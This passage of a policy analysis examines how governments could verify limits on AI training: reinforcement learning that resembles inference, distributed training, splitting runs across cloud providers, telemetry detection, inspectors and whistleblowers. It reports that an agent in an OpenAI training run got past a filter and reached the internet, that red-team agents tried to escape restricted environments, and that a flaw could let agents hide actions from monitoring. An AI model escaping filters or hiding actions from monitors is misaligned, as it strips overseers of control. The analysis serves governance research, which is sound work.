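Pre-training still fits that description fairly well. OpenAI increased the computation it used for pre-training about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Leading developers have since shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a pre-trained model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, credit RL with the major gains in ability in the months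 before January 2026.

### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of three steps, described by Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*:

1. The model generates several answers to each task in a batch.
2. A checker scores the answers, for example by running the code that the model wrote.
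3. The training software changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The updated model then generates answers to the next batch. If it gives eight answers to a maths problem and two are right, the next update makes answers like those two more likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from them under one common method, even though the chips have done the same amount of work.

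The first step is inference, which uses the same kind of software that serves customers and usually takes most of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each cycle, and measured 49% and 58% themselves. The share rises as answers get longer. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64.3% for a model with seven billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation uses up to 70% of the computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.

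Generation takes a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. By the rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains once on every token the model generates. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. If generation takes 70% of the time and training the other 30%, the chips perform operations seven times as fast during training as during generation.

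This makes it harder to estimate the size of a run from a bill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the reinforcement learning rates, the customer who hires 48,000 H100s for 60 days would perform between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 9.8 × 10²⁵, which is two to eight times the actual figure.

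No leading developer appears to have published how much of its frontier models' training now consists of reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more computation on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the underlying model. This claim comes from a vendor's blog and concerns one specialised model, so it is weak evidence about the largest developers.

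### What a detector would see

Training is easiest to recognise during weight updates, which can be far apart in reinforcement learning. *SortedRL* reports that one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. If generation takes up 70% of the cycle, the whole cycle lasts 21 to 29 minutes, and about 70% of five-second recordings made at random times would contain only generation. A verifier might have to watch a chip for almost half an hour to be sure of recording an update.

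Some chips used in training may never update the model. Many developers save time by generating new answers while the model is still learning from earlier ones, and they can assign the two jobs to different chips. A sensor on a chip that only generates answers would correctly record inference, so the verifier would need another source of information to learn that the answers were being used for training.

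A verifier could look for differences between generating answers for training and serving customers. The generating chips need new weights after every update, whereas a chip that serves a finished model can keep the same weights for months. The load also differs, because generating chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest answer, while chips serving customers keep receiving new requests. In one round that *EfficientRollout* describes, half the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds.

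Researchers have not yet shown that such signs are reliable. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of training, all of which learn from fixed data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* lists ordinary supervised training, training on several GPUs and fine-tuning. Kimpson and colleagues simulated only synchronised training with a cycle of roughly one second. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so their detection rates may not apply to it.

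The closest evidence comes from the third round of the telemetry experiment, in which the attacker mixed training with inference. The classifier caught only about half of the disguised training until it had learned from related disguises. Reinforcement learning normally mixes training with inference, even when nobody is trying to hide it. A classifier would therefore probably need examples of reinforcement learning before a regulator could rely on its results. Researchers could record these examples on equipment they already have, at least for small models.

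The European Commission counts generating non-public training data as part of training, so generating answers during reinforcement learning should count too. But a chip generating those answers is running inference. Even a perfect classifier that labelled each chip by the work it was doing would then miss much of the computation that the law counts as training.

### More computation at the time of use

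A developer can also improve a finished model's results without changing its weights, by using more inference. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is about 95% for 60 attempts. Those 60 attempts use 60 times as much inference computation as one attempt, but no more training computation.

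Making many attempts helps only with problems that the model can sometimes solve. Epoch AI similarly suggests that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning, but further training can enable the model to solve new tasks. It cautions that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

A threshold on training computation does not count this extra inference. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example stays below the EU's threshold however long its answers are. By the 2ND rule, it uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for one of 100,000 tokens, and the longer answer may be far better. Training computation is therefore a weaker guide to what a model can do than it was when most models answered immediately.

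Inference also needs far less hardware in one place. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs for training but can run on only a few. But the paper also argues that if dangerous results require a very large amount of inference, only large clusters can provide it, and those may already be under observation. The amount required depends on the task and will probably fall as models improve. Epoch AI notes that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops rapidly over time.

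### The same ability for less computation

Better training methods have a similar effect on thresholds. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after y years it is:

C = C₀ / gʸ

C₀ is the amount needed today. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁶ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. That would be well below the threshold in California and New York, and only just above the EU's.

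*The Closing Window* cites estimates of g ranging from 3 to 60 a year. The table applies both ends of that range to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

| Time from now | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The rate at which training becomes more efficient greatly affects the size of the sites a verifier must look for. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 26,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, which draw about 39 megawatts. If efficiency triples each year, an equivalent run two years later would need about 2,900 H100s and 4.3 megawatts. If efficiency improves sixtyfold each year, it would need about seven H100s.

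Neither column is a forecast. Ability has no single unit, so an estimate based on how well a model predicts text may differ greatly from one based on exam questions. A new method may also help large models more than small ones, or help only with certain tasks. Even at the lower rate, though, models as capable as those a fixed threshold was written to cover would fall below it within a few years.

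Gains in training efficiency matter most if the threshold is meant to control a particular dangerous ability. To keep up, the regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly, which would bring in more developers, smaller sites and more permitted work that resembles the forbidden kind. If the threshold is only meant to identify whoever is at the frontier, it can stay fixed for longer, because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to make their runs smaller.

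### Training spread over several sites

Large training runs have been easy to locate partly because the copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. A gradient for a 70-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up 140 gigabytes, and links fast enough to carry that much data so often are much easier to provide within one building.

Newer methods let copies of a model train independently for longer between exchanges. These methods often reduce communication by as much as a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). Training a large model then no longer requires a large site, so a verifier who searches for large sites may find only part of a run, or none of it.

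Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, from decentralised training, in which many contributors supply computing power and nobody is in overall control. Policy discussions often confuse the two. No project had fully decentralised its training by 2025.

Leading companies already train single models across several data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has published the distances between the data centres. Companies do this mainly because they may be unable to get enough electricity for their next model in one place. These data centres are still large, so governments can find them in the same ways as before, but it is difficult to tell that they are working on the same model.

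Decentralised runs have been much smaller. By 2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models performed worse than others of similar size. Covenant-72B, trained in a distributed run in 2026, has 72 billion parameters, which indicates how quickly the methods have improved. The number of operations used in training also depends on how much text the model learned from, so the parameter count alone doesn't show how close the run came to a legal threshold.

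In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from simulations that a well-funded developer could evade current and proposed thresholds by distributing its training, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

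*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more sceptical view from Mueller, who argues that AI computation is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about the importance of hardware. Spreading out a training run does not reduce the computation it needs, so somebody still has to buy and power the chips. The largest companies can also adopt any useful new method, which should keep them ahead.

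The trend toward spreading training across sites would affect a chip registry less than it would affect satellite images or a meter at one site. But it would worsen the registry's existing weakness, which is that it can miss chips, because unregistered chips become more useful if they no longer need to be in one place.

### Splitting a run between cloud providers

A developer that rents its chips might divide a run among several providers so that each provider's share falls below the reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank deposits to avoid reports on large transactions. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers and regulators could detect it by combining records, most of which providers already keep.

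In their proposal, each provider marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a limit. The provider or regulator then adds up a customer's marked jobs if they follow one another or exchange a lot of data. If the total is too high, inspectors investigate.

The main argument for this method is that a developer can disguise a job by adding activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. Making training look like a weather simulation might confuse a classifier that relies on patterns in power use, but the developer would still have to rent enough chips for long enough to do the training, and the bill would record that.

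Their conclusion rests on five assumptions, which hold to very different degrees.

| Assumption | How far it holds in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | Plausible for the largest runs, but not for runs near 10²⁵ operations, which 1,000 H100s can finish in under eight months |
| Providers can measure the size, duration and data traffic of each job | Mostly holds, though only some providers keep detailed readings from each machine |
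| Providers identify their customers | Holds in part: providers collect names and payment details, but the general US identification rule never became final |
| Providers share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator | Mostly does not hold; Seferis and Fist call it only partially implemented |
| Developers want to finish within about 18 months | Fits companies in a commercial race, but not necessarily a violator during a pause |

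Shared reports matter most, because without them a provider cannot count jobs run with other providers alongside its own. Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle political rather than technical. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that customer identification and workload monitoring were developing too slowly to contain the risk.

The time limit depends on other developers continuing to advance. Seferis and Fist aim to make a hidden run take three years or more, by which time the rest of the field would have overtaken it. If the other developers have all agreed to stop, a violator that takes three years may still finish ahead of everyone else.

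The method would also flag a lot of permitted work. To prevent anyone from completing 10²⁶ operations in under three years, the speed limit would have to be about that of 2,100 H100s running at half their peak speed. Any company that served a popular chatbot from a cluster of that size would exceed it. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few companies to be able to afford frontier training, so inspectors would have few cases to check. As more companies run inference on this scale, the false alarms become harder to accept without a reliable way to rule out jobs that are not training.

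*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* goes further and claims that the defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider. That seems too strong, because the limits on total computation and speed would still flag the job. But inspectors would have much more work without a classifier to help them choose which jobs to examine first.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a training run could work with almost no exchange of data. They thought this unlikely at frontier scale, partly because the decentralised models they knew of had at most a billion parameters. The later runs, which trained models with 10 billion and 72 billion parameters, weaken that reason, although they still had to exchange data.

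Seferis and Fist argue that providers could use this method, but they did not test it on real customer records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. To test it, several competing providers would have to pool records of their largest customers, including some jobs that a test team had deliberately split among them.

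## Which interventions the evidence can support

Proposals for governing AI development differ greatly in how much a verifier would have to see. In the table, "in use" means that somebody applies the method to working data centres, whether or not it would catch an operator who cheats.

| Intervention | What the verifier must observe | How far anyone has shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Registering large clusters | Where the accelerators are, how many there are and who controls them | Partly in use: permits, satellite images, Nvidia's fleet software. No complete registry |
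| Reporting large training runs | The quantity of training computation, and which runs belong to one model | In use as self-reporting. Independent checks only as designs and small experiments |
| Capping training while allowing inference | The class of every large job, and the quantity of training | Laboratory tests on one to eight GPUs; simulation of a whole site; no tests on reinforcement learning |
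| Pausing one developer's training | The class of all the developer's jobs, and which model each job trains | As above for the class; the model's identity only in small laboratory tests |
| Limiting automated AI research | What AI agents are working on, and how much they do without people | Not shown by any outside measurement |
| Banning particular data, models or uses | The program, the data, the weights and the outputs | Laboratory tests on models with up to a few billion parameters; complete systems only on paper |

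The evidence supports registration best because registration requires only a location and a count. It restricts nothing by itself, but the other five interventions depend on it.

Reporting is common, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom for confirming that a reported amount of computation is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its large runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger version, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before releasing the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible, but it does not work for a developer that owns its data centres, because no second company is involved.

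Misclassifying a job would have much more serious consequences under a cap on training that exempts inference than under a reporting rule. It could stop a company from serving its customers, rather than just prompt a question from an official. A government could avoid classifying jobs by limiting the number of chips a company may use, but a limit low enough to prevent large training runs would also prevent large inference services.

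### Limiting automated research

In automated AI research, AI agents write the code, run the experiments and choose what to try next. On the chips, this work consists of inference and many training runs too small to reach any compute threshold. An agent improving a training algorithm produces the same class of workload as one repairing a shop's website.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the US government define in advance the level of automation that would pose severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A verifier would then have to distinguish risky research from safety research, even though both use the same agents and chips.

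For this reason, the proposal depends on what companies disclose about incidents and about their progress in automating research. Two bills in Congress would require some disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about models that a company uses only internally, including any that have shown, without prompting, that they can substantially speed up AI research. Both bills cover models that outsiders cannot test, but officials would learn only what the company chose to record and report truthfully.

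### Could an outsider have confirmed OpenAI's pause?

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 resembles what a pause agreement might contain. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the filter that should have kept it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had tested the system further and confirmed that it had closed the gap.

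OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement about resuming to 23 October, 22 days after training restarted.

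An outsider would first have had trouble telling which models the pause covered, because OpenAI's sentence says "most capable models" without naming any or giving a measure of capability. Training a smaller model produces the same kind of cycle in the power draw, so a detector could have found training that the pause allowed. During an earlier pause, in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while smaller-scale training continued.

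If OpenAI had stopped training by switching its chips off, a power meter could have confirmed it. But chips that stop training can serve customers instead, so the verifier would probably have needed to distinguish training from inference. A meter on each site's supply might have shown that no large synchronised run was under way. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to the 3,168 five-minute recordings in eleven days, would have produced about 32 alarms even if no training took place. The method that accumulates evidence over time would have produced far fewer, provided that OpenAI's inference resembled the inference in the simulation.

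However, OpenAI said the training it resumed was reinforcement learning, which the published detection experiments did not include. Much of that training is itself inference, so the outsider would have needed readings from the chips that update the weights, or records of where the generated answers went.

A small violation would have been hard to rule out. If 5,000 H100s had continued training at half their peak speed for 11 days, they would have performed about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. But this training would have improved a model OpenAI had already trained.

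An outsider could not have confirmed the evaluation part from signals that show only the class of workload, because testing a finished model is inference, just like serving customers. The two differ only in their tasks and purpose. To tell them apart, the outsider would have needed the prompts, the list of scheduled jobs, or a person inside the company who could see either.

**Inference with tool use.** When a model uses a tool, it writes a command, another program runs it, and the model reads the result. A cloud provider might see traffic between the GPUs and the machines that run the tools, but a tap at the edge of the site might detect none of it, because those machines can be inside the site. The agent in the September incident was supposed to search a stored, offline copy of the web, and as long as it did, its tool use created no internet traffic.

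Some tool use during the pause was also legitimate. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and it resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. The reports do not identify the models those agents used. An outsider who detected tool use would have had to determine whether it came from the paused work or from the tests that OpenAI required before ending the pause.

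OpenAI also promised not to resume training the model involved in the incident. Checking that would require tracking the model's weights, because the company could copy them and continue training them under another name. Hashes of the weights and records of later training could expose this, as in Shavit's scheme, but no one has demonstrated such a check on a frontier model.

An evaluator inside the company could have checked several of these points quickly, but internal records can also have gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

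### What people inside can tell a verifier

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on instruments: security features on the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The methods that rely on people already exist, and people can explain what a job was for, which can't be determined from a power reading. How well these methods work is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

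Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18%. Companies that automate their research may need fewer people for a large project, which would make whistleblowing a weaker safeguard.

Employees do not decide independently whether to report, since one dismissal can discourage all of them. If fear reduced each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.2%, the chance that at least one of 200 people reports would fall from 87% to 33%.

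A dispute at OpenAI shows how this could happen. The company suspected three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security officers asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with the outsider. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. It says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute that account and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

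The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that they also deny the leak, and quotes Wang's worry that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had other reasons to worry about its secrets. But a whistleblower programme can't work if employees don't know whom they may talk to. Baker and colleagues recommend narrow, non-public channels, which would at least let an employee report a forbidden run without sending model designs to an outsider.

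Resident inspectors could investigate without waiting for someone to come forward. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic later agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its hardware, offices and internal tools. The agreement excludes some information, including model architectures. An evaluator could still check whether a run had stopped, but might lack the details to calculate how much computation it had used.

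Such evaluators also depend on the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot's findings. An evaluator can examine only the clusters the company reveals, and a foreign government has little reason to trust an evaluator that an American company admitted on its own terms. International inspectors would need a right of access and a reporting channel that neither side could block.

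Intelligence agencies can look for what a company or state has not declared, without needing an agreement. They might intercept messages about a secret cluster or recruit someone who works there. But other countries may find the evidence hard to verify, and the agency may refuse to share it for fear of exposing its source. A government can therefore use intelligence more easily to decide where to request an inspection than to convince other countries that a violation occurred.

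### How much doubt a treaty can tolerate

Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem of ambiguous signals. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven, according to an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks.

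Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much access it would allow, not on a technical calculation. Access was a concern because an inspector could also spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the text of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

Suppose seismographs record 100 unexplained events in a year, and ten of them are secret nuclear tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test, three visits have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and seven visits have a 53% chance. More visits reduce the doubt but never remove it, so governments have to judge what chance is good enough. Negotiators on AI would face the same kind of choice when deciding how many false alarms to accept, how many chips to inspect and how large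 a violation they were prepared to miss.

Warhead inspection addresses the other half of the problem, which is how to check something without seeing it. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real nuclear warhead cannot simply open it, because the design is secret. There are two ways to proceed:

- **Attributes.** The two sides agree on a list of properties, for example that the object contains plutonium, that the plutonium is of weapons grade, and that its mass exceeds a certain amount. An instrument measures the radiation and shows only whether the object passes each test.
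- **Template.** The instrument records the radiation from a reference warhead and then checks whether other objects match. The inspector need not know what the pattern means.

A decoy containing the right material might pass an attribute test. A template is more specific than an attribute test if the reference object is genuine. Kimpson's signature check works like a template. The telemetry classifier is closer to an attribute test because it looks for features that training jobs share.

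The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Warheads of a given type change little over the years, but an AI operator's models, software and customer requests change constantly, so a reference recording like Kimpson's soon goes out of date. The incentives also differ, because a cheater in dismantlement wants a decoy to pass as a warhead so that it can keep the real one, while a cheater in AI wants forbidden work to pass as permitted work and can keep adjusting the software until it does.

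A trained model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fit on a small disk. Inspectors can confirm that a state has dismantled a particular warhead, but deleting a forbidden model from one cluster proves little about whether other copies exist. Governments therefore have to detect a forbidden training run early enough to stop it.

War on the Rocks also considers how easily outsiders can recognise a technology. Fixed missile silos are large and look unlike civilian buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international verification. A large enough AI cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do permitted and forbidden work on the same equipment.

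States' motives for limiting AI may also differ from their motives for limiting nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it whatever happened. A state that believes a lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage may not want a limit even if verification is perfect.

### Better detection also exposes more secrets

Better sensors and analysis could make agreements easier, since states could learn more without sending inspectors into sensitive buildings. War on the Rocks accepts this but argues that better monitoring also creates a new problem, because a program that can identify a forbidden run from power and network data can also infer things such as how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are, and which sites support military work.

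Even very limited reports can reveal a lot when combined. A rival learns almost nothing from a single statement that a cluster stayed below its limit, but might work out when the next model will be ready by combining a year of such statements with satellite images, job advertisements and equipment shipments. The rival can also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. A state that agrees to monitoring today therefore has to guess what someone could infer from the data in five years.

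War on the Rocks proposes filterability as the remedy. The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's design for MIRI attempts this separation by sending the verifier only hashes, but their number and timing still reveal something about activity. War on the Rocks calls it a conjecture that any system can achieve the separation against a hostile state.

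The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists two other approaches. In confidential computing, a developer and an evaluator agree on a test program, and special hardware runs it on the developer's model without showing either side the other's private data. Recent chips offer this, though probably not securely enough to keep out every state. In the other approach, rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. This might protect both sides' secrets during sensitive tests, but it would not show what either state was running elsewhere.

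The argument about secrets is strongest against continuous, detailed monitoring. It is weaker against a registry of large clusters, since rivals can often learn that these exist from satellite images. It is also weaker within one country, where a regulator can already demand confidential business records. Between rival states, however, secrecy could prevent agreement even on a monitoring system that works technically.

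### Build now, research first, or regulate something else

Shavit, Baker and colleagues, and MIRI's researchers all think verification is workable enough to base interventions on. Shavit estimates that a few hundred inspectors could cover the world's large training runs if chips kept the right records. Cankaya argues that much of the equipment for a first system is already on sale, so states would not have to wait for new chips.

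Baker and colleagues rely on redundancy. Any one of their six layers could verify compliance alone if it were complete, and a violator would have to defeat all six. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. The researchers drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified.

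But the layers may not fail independently. A state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder to recruit spies. A state that controls the factory might tamper with the chips and the sensors together. Baker and colleagues also say that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until research has progressed much further. Their argument supports funding several methods at once, but it does not show that states could rely on any combination of them today.

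Fist and colleagues would begin with research and leave open whether to impose limits later. They are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they fear that a crisis could lead governments to adopt crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They argue that any measure taken now should be cheap or useful even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. Research on verification meets this standard because a government that never pauses AI development could still use the results to check compliance with its export rules.

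Delay also carries risks. Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimate that chips able to meter their own computation need 18 months to four years of development. It would then take about four more years for enough data centres to have them. A state that began at the end of 2026 would have widespread metering between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, distributed training and more efficient methods may have made large clusters less important. This timeline also makes a strict limit next year difficult, because it would have to rely on existing chips and added sensors. Governments could begin with registration and reporting, which need no new chips, while the research continues.

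Other critics doubt that computation is the right target. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Small models often outperform much larger ones, so a threshold may burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Her argument has grown stronger since then, because the computation needed for a given ability has fallen rapidly and distributed training has advanced.

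Supporters of thresholds reply that the amount of computation is only a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. This answers Hooker if the tests follow and the threshold moves with the technology, but not if the law treats every model below the threshold as safe. Baker and colleagues concede that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on operations, does not show that the rule reduces the danger. Hooker's objection is weaker against a temporary pause at the frontier, because the largest runs do need huge amounts of hardware.

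Monitoring could also give too much power to whoever controls it. An agency that could see every large job would know the plans of every major developer, and one that could also switch off their chips could favour its friends. Fist and colleagues reject any new regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Baker and colleagues would monitor only very large jobs and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Both safeguards weaken enforcement. The size limit leaves smaller runs unobserved, and an approving party friendly to a violator could delay a response until the training was complete. States would have to weigh the risk of violations against the risk that the enforcer abuses its power.

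### The political position in December 2026

The demand in *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, depends on a capacity that no government has yet demonstrated, because automated research is among the hardest activities to verify from outside. The promises to embed evaluators are the most direct response so far, but they are voluntary.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). An external auditor with access to job records could confirm much that a power meter can't. But how useful the accord is for verification depends on who chooses the auditor, what the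 company must show and whether the auditor may publish a bad result.

The United States and China have begun talks, which they must do before they can inspect each other's clusters. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel lets each government decide what to disclose and gives neither a right to check what the other discloses.

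War on the Rocks suggests a more modest first agreement than a cap. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size on covered chips, and a joint body would compare the declarations with chip inventories and other evidence. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither could start a very large run in secret without breaking the agreement. If a violation went undetected, the other side would lose some warning time, which is less serious than falling behind while obeying a ban. The system would still need a list of the chips and a way to find undeclared training. Both governments would also have to prefer mutual warning to the chance of a secret lead, and a country that expected to stay ahead might refuse.
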